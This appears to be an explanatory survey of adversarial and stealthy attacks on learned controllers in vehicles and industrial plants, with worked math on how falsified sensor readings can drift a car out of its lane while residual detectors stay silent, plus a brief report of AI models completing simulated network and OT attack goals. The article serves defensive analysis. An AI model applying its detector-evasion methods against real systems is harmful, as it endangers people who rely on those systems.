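# Adversarial inputs to learned controllers in vehicles, industrial plants and medical devices

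## What is an adversarial input to a controller?

An adversarial input is an input that an attacker chooses in order to make a system produce a wrong or unsafe output. Much of the research on such inputs concerns classifiers, such as spam filters and image recognition software, where the direct damage is a wrong label. A controller's output changes a physical process by turning a steering wheel, opening a valve or setting a dose of insulin. An attacker who can cause a wrong output can therefore try to push the process past a safety constraint, which is a limit that must hold at all times, such as the edge of the lane, the rim of the tank or the lowest safe level of blood glucose. Engineers now often train controllers, or the components that supply their inputs, on data instead of writing them as rules. These learned controllers have the known weaknesses of machine learning, which can then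 affect the physical process.

Operators usually have monitors that raise an alarm when a process behaves oddly, so a careful attacker has to get past those as well. The best-known precedent, Stuxnet, involved no machine learning. This computer worm, discovered in 2010, targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plants, replayed sensor data and reportedly destroyed centrifuges (Ahmed and Zhou, 2020, *Challenges and Opportunities in CPS Security*).

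### Once round the loop

In a car that keeps itself in its lane, the plant (control engineers' term for the physical process under control) is the car on its road. Its state is the set of quantities that describe it at a given moment, such as position in the lane, heading and speed. Sensors, such as a camera, a radar and a speedometer, measure parts of the state, always with some noise. An estimator infers the state from those readings. The controller then picks an action, such as a steering angle, and the actuators (the steering motor, the throttle and the brakes) carry it out. The car moves, the camera records the road from a slightly different place, and the cycle repeats. This cycle, in which readings determine actions and actions change the next readings, is called the closed loop.

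Engineers most commonly train the part that reads the camera. *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (Jiao, Liang and colleagues, 2021) describes how openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, worked at the time. A neural network took the current image and a memory of earlier ones, and returned the left and right lane lines, a predicted path, and confidence scores for the lines. Everything after that was conventional. A planner averaged the lines and the path, weighted by the confidence scores, and a model predictive controller, which computes steering from a simplified model of the car's motion, followed the result. In *SoK*, a review of attacks on the AI in self-driving cars, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that this modular design was dominant in industry because it is easier to debug and to fit with hard safety rules.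 They also wrote that networks running straight from sensor data to driving decisions were used only for demonstration, which is no longer true. In both designs, an error in the learned part affects the steering.

The detector runs alongside the control loop and tests whether the readings make sense. Ahmed and Zhou explain the idea with a water tank. The level changes at a rate equal to inflow minus outflow, divided by the area of the tank. An estimator can therefore predict the next level from the present level and the commands to the valve and the pump. The residual is the difference between the actual reading and the predicted one. In normal operation, noise makes the residual fluctuate around zero. The detector computes a statistic from the residuals and raises an alarm when the statistic passes a threshold.

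Detectors differ mainly in the statistic they compute. A chi-squared detector takes the latest residual and scales it by its usual variance. A cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, adds up residuals over time after subtracting a fixed allowance, so that a small deviation counts if it persists. For all of them, the threshold is hard to choose. *Formal Synthesis of Monitoring and Detection Systems for Secure CPS Implementations* (2020) illustrates this with a low threshold that lets harmless noise set off the alarm and a high one that misses a real attack. Engineers usually choose the threshold based on the false-alarm rate, the share of tests that raise an alarm when there is no attack. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) gives a procedure for calculating the threshold of a CUSUM or chi-squared detector from a desired false-alarm rate. A threshold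 that keeps false alarms rare also leaves a range of deviations that go uninvestigated, and an attacker can work within that range.

The detector's source of data is another weakness. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) places the detector next to the controller, where it has only the readings that reach the controller and the commands the controller sends. If someone alters a reading on the way, the controller and the detector both work from the altered version.

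### Adversarial examples in image classifiers

The learned part of a controller is a particular concern because of a discovery about image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took an image *x* that a classifier *f* labelled correctly and looked for the smallest change *r* that would make *f*(*x* + *r*) equal a chosen wrong label *l*, with *x* + *r* still a valid image. For every network and every image they tried, they found a change that people could hardly see. They called the altered images adversarial examples.

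Random noise of the same size has far less effect. Szegedy and colleagues tested a network that read handwritten digits, with pixel brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. Chosen changes averaging 0.058 on that scale made it misclassify every image in its training set, while random noise of strength 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors. When they fed examples made for one digit classifier to another, the second network misclassified between 2% and 87% of them, depending on the pair. Even networks trained on entirely separate data misclassified some of the examples made for each other. An attacker may therefore be able to make adversarial inputs without having the exact network under attack.

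A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) described these changes as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". It argued that networks are vulnerable to them mainly because they respond largely linearly to their inputs, whereas earlier explanations had blamed nonlinearity and overfitting. The intent matters for a controller because a network can be very reliable under noise and still fail on an input that someone searched for.

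### What the closed loop changes

Results from attacks on classifiers don't transfer directly to cars. A wrong answer from a classifier is already a failure, but a wrong output inside a control loop may have no consequence. Shen and colleagues give the example of a car that misses an object still too far away to matter for braking, and of a tracking module that bridges a gap of missed detections. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested representative earlier attacks that hide objects from a car's vision system, and none caused a collision or a traffic violation in a closed-loop driving setup. The same study then designed attacks using a model of the whole driving system, and these had much stronger effects. The earlier attacks failed largely because their designers had targeted the network without considering the rest of the car.

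The loop can also make small errors worse. Sato and Chen (2022) point out in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* that each camera frame depends on the outputs for earlier frames, because steering changes the position from which the car sees the road. If a single error moves the car slightly to the left, the next frame shows it off centre and the controller steers back. But when an error recurs in every frame, always to the same side, the controller keeps correcting towards the wrong line, and the car can leave its lane even though no single output looked alarming.

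Accuracy on single images is a poor guide to how well a car will keep its lane. Sato and Chen simulated driving with several lane-detection networks, generating each new view from recorded footage, and measured how far the car strayed from the centre of its lane. Without an attack, the networks with better accuracy scores tended to keep the lane less well. Under attack, the scores had almost no relation to how far the car strayed. This is because the usual score treats all lane lines alike, including those of neighbouring lanes, and gives distant points the same weight as near ones. A car can stay in its lane when the detected lines are somewhat displaced, provided they run parallel to the real ones, but an error that barely lowers the score can make it leave the lane.

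### The attacker's problem in symbols

So the attacker needs a sequence of inputs, and its success depends on where the plant goes. Let *k* count the time steps and write *x*ₖ for the state of the plant. A sensor delivers the reading *y*ₖ. The attacker adds a change *a*ₖ, so that *ỹ*ₖ = *y*ₖ + *a*ₖ reaches the controller. The controller computes an action *u*ₖ from the readings it has received, and the plant moves on:

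*x*ₖ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₖ, *u*ₖ, *w*ₖ),

where *w*ₖ stands for disturbances such as wind. The detector forms the residual *r*ₖ = *ỹ*ₖ − *ŷ*ₖ, with *ŷ*ₖ the predicted reading, and computes from the residuals a statistic *g*ₖ. It raises an alarm when *g*ₖ reaches the threshold *τ*. Finally, let *S* be the safe set, which contains all the states in which the safety constraint holds, and let *A* be the set of changes that the attacker is able to make.

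The plant starts inside *S*. The attacker looks for a sequence *a*₀, …, *a*_N such that

- *a*ₖ ∈ *A* at every step (the input is feasible),
- *x*ₖ ∉ *S* at some step (the plant becomes unsafe),
- *g*ₖ < *τ* at every step (the detector stays silent).

In words, the attacker tries to drive the plant out of its safe set at least once, using only changes within reach and never setting off the alarm. The safety and stealth conditions follow Teixeira and colleagues, who count an attack as successful when the state leaves the safe set and as stealthy when the residual stays under the alarm level from the start of the attack onwards. This stealth condition is stricter than some attackers need, because an alarm doesn't protect anyone if it sounds after the car has left the road or too late for anyone to react.

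Many striking results on images no longer apply once the attack has to be feasible. An attacker can easily change pixels at will on a computer, but on a road the attacker has to place something physical in the scene, and its appearance shifts as the car approaches. *a*ₖ therefore depends on the state of the car, and the attacker cannot set it freely at each step. Shen and colleagues treat the step from desired pixels to real objects as a separate research problem, and their review excludes studies that skip it. In a plant with networked sensors, *A* depends on which readings the attacker can reach.

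*Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reviews a version of the problem that measures the greatest loss of performance an attacker can cause while the detector's statistic stays within its threshold, rather than only whether the system leaves the safe set. In its example, a simulated chain of seven water tanks, the operator wants a steady level in the sixth tank but measures only the first. A false signal to the actuators drives the sixth tank's level far from its target while keeping the first close enough to normal to avoid detection. The controller is a simple proportional one, so stealthy harm does not require machine learning. However, a learned component can respond more sharply to small changes in its input. If a tiny change in an image can greatly change the network's output, the attacker may be able to move the plant further with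 the same small disturbance in the readings.

Real residuals are noisy, so a detector tuned to a certain false-alarm rate sometimes goes off with no attacker present, and a long spell without any alarm would itself be odd. The usual definition of a stealthy attack therefore covers not only attacks that raise no alarm, but any attack under which the detector alarms no more often, or hardly more often, than in normal operation. The 2017 study of CUSUM and chi-squared detectors uses attacks that raise no alarm as a convenient test case because they are easy to compute and to compare across systems. Anand and colleagues also mention work on attackers who accept some risk of detection and let the statistic go slightly over the threshold.

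### Attacks, faults and unusual situations

Sensors also fail without an attacker, and snow sometimes covers roads. In the equations, these cases look almost the same as an attack. Teixeira and colleagues include a fault signal in their model of the plant and use the same term for physical tampering, since a leak and a theft of water lower the level in a tank in the same way. An attacker can choose a signal to match the reading the estimator predicts, but a fault matches it only by accident. A stuck level sensor, for example, keeps reporting the old level after the valve opens, and the residual grows. Some faults, such as a slowly drifting sensor, do escape notice for a while.

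Anand and colleagues illustrate this with an electric motor whose speed and torque readings both go to the controller over a network. A motor's speed limits how much torque it can deliver, so a false speed reading is easy to catch because the torque reading may no longer fit it. An attacker who wants to stay hidden has to falsify the torque reading as well, so that the two agree. A broken speed sensor doesn't affect the torque reading, so the mismatch remains visible.

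A network can also go wrong in an unusual situation, without an attack or a sensor fault. On a snow-covered road, for example, it may fail because its training data contained few such roads. Jiao and colleagues found that the confidence scores of openpilot's network dropped as the car approached an adversarial patch on the road. They interpret a low score as a sign of either heavy environmental noise or an attack, since the score alone can't distinguish the two. Their defence responds to both with a more cautious path and tighter limits on speed and steering. That seems sensible, since the car needs protection in either case. However, the defence relies on the attack lowering the score, and an attacker who knows this has a reason to look for inputs that keep the score high.

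An attacker can also benefit when an attack is mistaken for a fault. Teixeira and colleagues note that blocked sensor messages are trivially easy to notice, but an operator may blame a bad network connection. *The system dynamics analysis, resilient and fault-tolerant control for cyber-physical systems* (2024) uses two tests to try to distinguish the causes, one for faults at the plant and one for attacks at the control station. The attack test runs only if the fault test has found nothing. This works only if the attacker cannot disturb the fault test.

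The distinction also affects what counts as evidence of safety. Engineers can estimate how often a part fails by running many copies of it for a long time, because faults occur more or less at random. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as lying in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an ordinary image will rarely hit. A long record of trouble-free driving is good evidence about faults and common road conditions, but it provides very little evidence about an input that someone deliberately searched for.

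## What can the attacker know and change?

How far an attacker can push a plant depends on access. Teixeira and colleagues describe that access along three axes. One is what the attacker knows in advance about the plant, the controller and the detector. Another is which signals the attacker can read during the attack, such as sensor readings and commands to the actuators. The last is which signals the attacker can alter or block. In symbols, the attacker's change at step *k* is

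*a*ₖ = *φ*(*K*, *I*ₖ),

where *K* is the prior knowledge, *I*ₖ is the data the attacker has gathered up to that step, and *φ* is the rule that turns both into a change. The signals within reach determine which parts of *a*ₖ the attacker can set at all.

Several known attacks have a place on these axes:

| Attack | Known in advance | Signals read | Signals altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropping | Nothing | Some readings or commands | None |
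| Denial of service | Nothing | None | Some signals blocked |
| Replay | Nothing | The signals to be replayed | The same signals |
| Zero-dynamics | Exact dynamics of the plant | None | Commands to the actuators |
| Covert | Plant, controller and detector | All readings and commands | All readings and commands |

In a replay attack, the attacker records normal readings and later feeds them to the controller while the plant does something else. This requires access to the right signals but no model of the plant. In a zero-dynamics attack, the attacker works out beforehand a series of false commands whose effects cancel out in the readings. This requires exact knowledge of the plant, but the attacker doesn't need to listen in or know anything about the controller or the detector.

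Knowledge and access can therefore substitute for each other. But a replay on only some channels may be detected, because the other sensors still show what the plant is doing. In an experiment with four connected water tanks, Teixeira and colleagues needed to know how the tanks affected one another to keep their physical disturbance out of the readings they had not replaced.

### Levels of knowledge

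*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), similarly classifies attacks by the stage of learning and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. An adversarial input to a controller already in use counts as evasion. Poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data or the model, is a separate class.

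The NIST taxonomy lists six attacker capabilities. Evasion attacks use control over the inputs the model receives in use, which corresponds to Teixeira's axis of altered signals, and sometimes query access, the ability to submit inputs and see the model's outputs. The other four capabilities concern the training data, its labels, the model's parameters and the source code. None of the six covers reading a plant's signals over time, so the taxonomy describes an attack on the neural network in a car better than an attack on the whole control loop.

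A white-box attacker, in NIST's terms, knows everything about the machine learning system, including its training data and architecture. Control engineers use the term differently. In ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems*, white-box knowledge means a precise model of the plant, the estimator's settings, the noise statistics and the detector's threshold. An attacker can have one kind of knowledge without the other. For example, anyone can download openpilot's network, but the download doesn't show how a particular car responds to the steering. The early object-hiding attacks, which caused no collisions in a closed loop, were also developed without this knowledge of the car.

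Grey-box attackers know part of the system. They may know a network's architecture but not its parameters, or have data similar to its training data. In research on control systems, Teixeira and colleagues analyse an attacker who slowly adds a constant offset to the signals. The attacker needs only a limited model of the plant and no information about its current state.

A query-only attacker, whom NIST calls black-box, knows little or nothing about the model but can test it. Vassilev and colleagues consider this the most practical setting, and report that recent methods can fool classifiers, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries. However, *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found such attacks less effective against real cloud services than research papers had claimed. It attributes the difference to several common mistakes in how those papers measured success. A car is harder to query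 than a cloud service because its network doesn't return outputs to outsiders. The attacker would need to test a copy of the system, or build a substitute network and hope that inputs made for it also work on the real one.

The attacker studied by ud din and colleagues has no model of the plant, the estimator or the detector, and learns only from recordings of normal driving. In simulation, the attack pushed a car out of its lane without setting off the detectors they tested. This attacker still needs a great deal of access. The study assumes long, good-quality recordings, the ability to read and overwrite messages on the vehicle's network, and driving conditions during the attack that match the recorded ones.

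### Scene, signal and network

An attacker can falsify what a controller observes by changing the scene in front of a sensor, the signal that reaches the sensor, or the message that carries the reading. All three are observation attacks, meaning they leave the controller itself unchanged.

An attacker can change the scene without access to the vehicle by putting a sticker on a sign or a patch on the road, which the camera then records accurately. The object must work despite distortions, which Vassilev and colleagues list as viewing distance, angle, lighting and the limits of the camera. They also note that an object detector is harder to fool than an image classifier, because the attacker has to mislead it in many candidate regions of different sizes. The object has an effect only while it is in view, and it may affect just one kind of sensor. For example, a printed pattern that misleads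 a camera has no effect on the wheel-speed sensors.

An attacker can also work from a distance by transmitting a false version of the sensor's normal input, such as a counterfeit satellite-navigation signal or light that imitates a lidar reflection. The attacker has to stay within range throughout the attack, which is difficult when the target is moving, but can vary the signal as the situation changes. A lidar calculates distance from the delay between a laser pulse and its reflection, so false light that arrives at the wrong moment produces a distance the attacker did not intend, or no reading at all. The false signal does not affect other kinds of sensors, and a false satellite position will eventually disagree with the distance the wheels have covered.

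The network gives an attacker the most control, because they can replace a reading at every step with any number they like. It also requires the deepest access. The attacker needs a device on the network or remote control of one, and ud din and colleagues also assume that the messages carry no authentication, so the receiver cannot check where they came from. The same paper cites car thefts in which criminals injected messages into the vehicle's network. Teixeira and colleagues wrote in 2012 that measurements and commands in industrial control commonly travelled over unprotected channels. They cite an experiment on an irrigation system in which someone pumped out water while false level readings hid the loss.

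Authentication can stop an outsider from inserting messages, but it doesn't help if the attacker has taken over the sensor's electronics, because the false readings then carry a valid signature. Sensors outside the attacker's control still measure the car's real movement, so the attack of ud din and colleagues has to produce false readings that fit the usual pattern of the untouched ones. Fewer false readings will fit when more sensors measure related quantities through separate channels.

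### How ISO/SAE 21434 rates an attack

Carmakers have to decide which routes to block first. ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, has them rate the feasibility of each attack path. According to itemis' *Attack Feasibility*, a software company's guide to the standard, it allows three rating methods. The most common one in early design scores the effort an attack would take by five factors:

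- the time needed to prepare and carry out the attack,
- the attacker's expertise,
- the attacker's knowledge of the component,
- the window of opportunity, meaning when and for how long the attacker has access,
- the equipment.

The resulting feasibility rating has four levels, from very low to high. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) explains that a high rating means the attack takes little effort. The effort for each step of an attack is added up, and if there are several ways to reach the same goal, the easiest one sets the rating. The company then combines feasibility with the severity of the damage to get a risk level, and decides whether to reduce, avoid, share or accept the risk. The standard uses no probabilities at this point because, as itemis explains, attackers choose the path of least effort and don't act at random.

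The routes into a controller differ widely on these factors. An attacker who puts a patch on a public road has a wide window of opportunity, but needs expertise in machine learning and knowledge of the car to design a patch that works. Sending a false speed reading over the car's network takes much less expertise in machine learning, but the window is narrower. According to ud din and colleagues, white-box studies implicitly assume an attacker who scores highly on expertise, knowledge and window of opportunity all at once. An attacker who learns from recordings doesn't need confidential knowledge, which makes the attack more feasible, but still needs time on the network to make the recordings.

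In 2026, two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network was hardened but had no human defenders. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reported that AI models also met all eight attack goals that the consultancy Booz Allen had set on an industrial testbed. Assessors can therefore rely less on attackers lacking expertise. However, researchers at the security company Forescout still had to give their AI system a lot of specialist help to move an exploit from one industrial controller to another, according to TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT*.

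Ratings also go out of date as published exploits and better tools make attacks easier. According to itemis, attack feasibility almost always rises over time. The standard therefore requires companies to check old ratings against new events.

### Have real attackers done this?

Attackers have sabotaged physical processes. Stuxnet scores highly on all of Teixeira's axes. It could record and manipulate data in the network that supervised the centrifuges, and its complexity suggests that its developers knew the equipment and software well. Triton, malware discovered in 2017 at a petrochemical site in Saudi Arabia, targeted the safety controllers, the separate computers that shut down a process when it becomes dangerous. The attackers tried to install their own code on these controllers, but some detected a fault and shut the process down, which led to the malware's discovery. Neither attack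 involved a learned controller or an input designed to exploit one. In both cases the attackers put malicious code on industrial controllers, which gave them more direct control than a misleading input would have.

In October 2026 Help Net Security reported that over the previous six months attackers had disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and had shut down a British gas-turbine site for four days. The report doesn't connect any of these incidents with a learned controller.

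Two reviews that looked for real cases found no confirmed attack on a learned controller by adversarial input. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident in any field that stemmed from adversarial examples. Two years later, Vassilev and colleagues described real-world evasion of face recognition, phishing detection and malware detection, but no case from a vehicle, an industrial plant or a medical device. They also mention cars that swerved towards oncoming traffic because of altered images, but these cases came from research.

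This is weak evidence that no such attack has happened. An incident database contains only what someone noticed and made public. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) surveyed practitioners and found machine learning security incidents that the media hadn't covered, although they were less common than ordinary security incidents. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) states that attacks on machine learning systems are much more frequent than many practitioners realise. A successful stealthy attack on a car could also look like an ordinary accident, giving investigators little reason to search for an adversarial input.

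Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers choose the easiest method that works and rarely need the methods that researchers study. Most of the methods studied compute gradients, which show how a network's output changes with each input value and therefore which pixels to change and in which direction. The team examined web pages from July 2022 that a commercial phishing detector could not classify with confidence. The attackers had used decades-old techniques, which Vassilev and colleagues describe as cropping, masking and blurring images. The fraudsters who tried to fool a US identity-checking service in 2020 also used simple methods, including masks and photographs of other people.

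Research has paid little attention to how much money and effort an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort. Researchers often estimate effort by the number of queries, but this can be misleading. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed only 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of the field. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers don't compute gradients, but they acknowledge, "We cannot prove it (yet)." *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies their argument to network intrusion detectors, where outsiders have no access to a model's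 gradients.

The usual reply is that defenders have to plan for the worst case. Vassilev and colleagues accept that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, and say the main reason to study them is to see how a system and its defences hold up against the strongest attacker. Testing against weaker attackers has a poor record. Later attacks have repeatedly defeated published defences, and one team got past 13 of them with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Engineers who tested those defences only against attackers who guess would have had no warning that the defences could be defeated.

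The evidence about easy attacks also comes mostly from fraud and spam, where attackers make many attempts and lose little when one fails. A saboteur may need to succeed only once, and Stuxnet shows that some will devote large resources to an attack. Still, both Stuxnet and Triton support part of the argument that attackers prefer easier methods, because their makers took a direct route through the control equipment. The easiest attack path is the better guide to what to protect first, and ISO/SAE 21434 already uses it. But a controller may stay in service for ten years or more while attacks on it get easier, so a safety claim needs to hold against an attacker who knows how the controller works.

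## How can harm build up while the alarm statistic looks normal?

An attacker who knows how a controller works can also work out how large a residual its detector tolerates. Control theorists have studied how much harm the attacker can do within that tolerance. The harm depends mostly on how the plant moves when nothing corrects it and on which sensors the attacker can falsify, and much less on whether the controller is learned.

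### The residual test in formulas

A detector that checks several readings at once has to allow for some being noisier than others, and for errors that tend to occur together. The chi-squared detector does this by computing

*g*ₖ = *r*ₖᵀ *S*⁻¹ *r*ₖ,

where *r*ₖ is the list of residuals at step *k*. *S* now stands for their covariance in normal operation, which records how much each residual varies and how strongly they vary together. For a single reading the formula reduces to *r*²/*S*, the square of the number of standard deviations by which the reading misses its prediction. If the noise is Gaussian, an alarm threshold *τ* of 9 corresponds to three standard deviations, and about 0.27% of normal samples exceed it. At ten samples a second, that already means a false alarm every 37 seconds or so.

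The estimator uses the same residual for another purpose, which is to correct its estimate of the state:

new estimate = predicted state + *K* · *r*ₖ.

Here *K* is the estimator's gain. With a gain of 0.1, the estimate moves by a tenth of the residual. The estimator corrects for every residual, even one far too small to raise an alarm, and the next prediction starts from the corrected estimate. An attacker who can produce a small residual of the same sign at every step can therefore move the estimate away from the true value.

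### Readings that agree with a false state

Some falsifications don't change the residual at all. Liu, Ning and Reiter proved this in 2009 for power grids, where an operator estimates the state of the network from many measurements made at the same moment. ud din and colleagues restate the theorem. The measurements follow *y* = *Hx* + *v*, where *x* is the state, *v* is noise and the matrix *H* describes how each sensor responds to the state. The operator finds the estimate *x̂* by weighted least squares, and the residual is *y* − *Hx̂*. Suppose the attacker adds *Hc* to the measurements, which is exactly the change that a real shift *c* in the state would cause. The estimate then moves by *c*, and the residual becomes

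(*y* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *y* − *Hx̂*,

the same as before.

Suppose a car has one sensor for the distance to the left lane line and another for the distance to the right one. In a lane of fixed width, the two distances have a fixed sum. If an attacker adds 0.3 m to the left reading only, the sum changes and the residual grows. But if the attacker also subtracts 0.3 m from the right reading, the two readings match what working sensors would report if the car were 0.3 m further to the right. No test on these two readings can then detect the attack, whatever its threshold.

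The theorem also implies that defenders should protect a set of sensors that is enough to determine the whole state by itself. The attacker needs to alter every sensor that would respond to the false shift, so if that set is out of reach, no false shift can stay hidden in this way.

### What the plant's motion adds

The grid operator in this theorem estimates the state afresh from each set of measurements. An estimator in a closed loop carries its last estimate forward through a model of the plant, so a false state also has to follow plausibly from the one before. For a linear plant, ud din and colleagues write this second condition as *c*ₖ₊₁ = *A* *c*ₖ, where the matrix *A* describes how the plant's state develops without control. To remain perfectly hidden, the false shift *c*ₖ has to change over time just as a real displacement of the plant would.

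The plant's modes determine how a displacement changes. A mode is a pattern of displacement that the plant multiplies by a fixed factor *λ* at each step. If *λ* is smaller than 1 in size, the mode is stable and the displacement dies out, as when a warm room cools to the temperature outside. If *λ* = 1, the mode is marginal and the displacement does not change. For example, a car that is half a metre off centre and parallel to the lane stays half a metre off until someone steers. If *λ* is larger than 1, the mode is unstable and the displacement grows by itself, like the tilt of a broomstick balanced on a hand.

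In 2010, Mo and Sinopoli worked out when a stealthy attacker can cause unlimited error in a linear plant with a Kalman filter, the standard estimator for such plants when the noise is Gaussian. As Khazraei, Hallyburton and colleagues state the condition in *Learning-Based Vulnerability Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022), the estimation error can grow without limit while the alarm rate stays below a chosen level if and only if the plant has an unstable mode that shows up only in sensors the attacker has compromised. The attacker can then start with a shift too small to notice, and the plant's own instability enlarges it. A single uncompromised sensor that responds to the mode prevents this.

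According to the same paper, falsifications designed from a linear model work on a nonlinear plant only near the operating point. Further away, the model's error grows and the detector raises an alarm. This gives defenders some protection, since few real plants are exactly linear, but less against an attacker with a better model.

Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2013) studied which attacks no test could detect in a plant without noise. As Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017) summarise the result in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, these attacks excite only the plant's zero dynamics, the internal movements that don't show up in the readings. A designer can check for such movements in advance, and some plants have none. But noise gives an attacker more ways to avoid detection, because a small inconsistency can pass as an ordinary fluctuation.

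### A worked example of slow drift

The figures in this example are invented for illustration. A car can move sideways by a margin *m* of 0.9 m before it leaves its lane. It estimates its sideways position from one sensor, ten times a second, with an estimator gain *K* of 0.1. The residual has a variance *S* of 0.04 m² (a standard deviation of 0.2 m). A position error neither grows nor decays by itself, so the mode is marginal. The controller responds quickly and keeps the estimated position at the centre of the lane.

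An attacker falsifies the sensor so that the average residual is *d* instead of zero. Each sample then moves the estimate by *K* · *d*, and the controller steers the real car the same distance the other way. The car uses up its margin *m* after *m*/(*Kd*) samples.

The defender's best simple test for a constant shift is to average the residuals. The mean of *N* independent residuals has a standard deviation of √(*S*/*N*), so a shift *d* is three standard deviations from zero when *N* = 9*S*/*d*².

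| Residual shift *d* | Drift per sample | Margin gone after | Mean three standard deviations off after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 m | 5 mm | 180 samples (18 s) | 144 samples (14.4 s) |
| 0.04 m | 4 mm | 225 samples (22.5 s) | 225 samples (22.5 s) |
| 0.025 m | 2.5 mm | 360 samples (36 s) | 576 samples (57.6 s) |
| 0.01 m | 1 mm | 900 samples (90 s) | 3,600 samples (6 min) |

At 0.05 m the test succeeds in time, with 36 samples to spare. At 0.025 m the car has left its lane well before the mean stands out. The break-even point is where the two numbers of samples are equal:

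*m*/(*Kd*) = 9*S*/*d*², so *d* = 9*SK*/*m* = 9 × 0.04 × 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.04 m.

When the shift is below this value, the attacker causes harm before the defender detects the shift, because the drift grows in proportion to the number of samples, while the evidence, measured in standard deviations, grows only with the square root of that number. Halving the shift doubles the time needed to cause the harm but quadruples the time needed to detect the shift.

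A detector that looks at one sample at a time has almost no chance of catching this attack. With the threshold at three standard deviations, a shift of 0.025 m raises the share of samples that set off an alarm from 0.27% to 0.29%. Over the 36 seconds of the attack, the operator can expect about one alarm with or without the attacker. A CUSUM detector should do better, but only if its allowance is smaller than the shift. With an allowance of 0.03 m per sample, its running sum would not build up on average.

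A sudden falsification is much easier to catch. If the sensor reading jumped by 0.9 m, the first residual would be 4.5 standard deviations. But the residual would then shrink, because the estimate moves a tenth of the remaining distance towards the false position at every step. After one second the residual would be about 0.31 m, or 1.6 standard deviations, and soon after that the false position would look normal. An operator who dismissed the first few alarms as a glitch would get no more.

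The break-even value depends on where the defender sets the limit. Even at the sample counts in the last column, the test would raise an alarm only about half the time, since noise can push the mean either way. A limit of two standard deviations lowers the break-even shift to about 0.018 m but makes false alarms much more frequent. Engineers can also influence the sensor noise, margin and gain in the formula. Lowering the gain slows the drift but also makes the estimator slower to follow a real displacement, for example after a gust of wind.

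A second, independent position sensor changes the outcome far more. Suppose the attacker can't falsify it, and the estimator uses it with a gain of 0.05 while everything else stays the same. Its residual shows the whole distance between the estimated and true positions, not just the small shift *d*, and the correction pulls the estimate back by 5% of that distance at every step. With *d* = 0.025 m, the drift stops at 0.1 × 0.025 / 0.05 = 0.05 m, however long the attack lasts. To use up the 0.9 m margin, the attacker would need a residual shift of 0.45 m, which averaging would reveal after about two samples.

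The second sensor has to measure position, though. One that measures only movement gives little protection, because a drift of 2.5 mm per sample is a sideways speed of 2.5 cm per second, which is easily lost in noise or a small calibration error. The attacker must also be unable to falsify both sensors together, as in the example with the two lane lines.

### Why some plants limit the drift

The car in the example drifts steadily because nothing in its motion brings it back. For a general mode with factor *λ*, a constant residual shift leads after *N* samples to an error of

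*K* · *d* · (*λ* + *λ*² + … + *λ*ᴺ).

Ud din and colleagues use a theorem containing this formula to explain why their vehicle attack works. In a stable mode, the powers of *λ* shrink and the sum approaches *λ*/(1 − *λ*), so the error stays bounded. In a marginal mode, every term is 1 and the error grows linearly, while in an unstable mode it grows geometrically.

With the figures from the example and *d* = 0.025 m, the error never exceeds 2.3 cm if *λ* is 0.9. At *λ* = 0.99 the limit is about 25 cm, still inside the margin of 0.9 m. At 0.999 it is 2.5 m, so a mathematically stable plant can still leave its safe set. At 1.02 the error exceeds the margin after 106 samples, compared with 360 in the example. In some plants with *λ* = 1, the error grows faster than in the simple example because one marginal quantity drives another. In a car, for instance, a constant heading error makes the position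 error grow steadily, so a steadily growing heading error makes the position error grow with the square of time.

The factor *λ* in this formula describes the plant without its controller. A controller is meant to make an unstable or drifting plant settle, but this one acts on the estimate. Each time it brings the estimated position back to the centre, it moves the real car away from the centre.

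ud din and colleagues conclude that in a marginal mode the ratio of accumulated harm to the shift in the detector's statistic grows without bound. This is correct for a detector that tests each sample separately, since the average of *g* rises only by *d*²/*S* and stays there. It makes the defender's position look worse than it is for a detector that accumulates evidence, as the first row of the table shows.

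### Limits on any detector

A defender could hope that a cleverer test would catch what the averaging test misses. To find out how much any test could achieve, Bai and colleagues compare two probability distributions: *P*, which describes the readings in normal operation, and *Q*, which describes them under attack. They measure the difference by the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

*D*(*Q*‖*P*) = ∫ *q* log(*q*/*p*),

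where *q* and *p* are the densities of the two distributions. For each possible series of readings, the logarithm measures how much more likely the series is under attack than without one. The divergence is the average of this evidence when an attack is in fact under way. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

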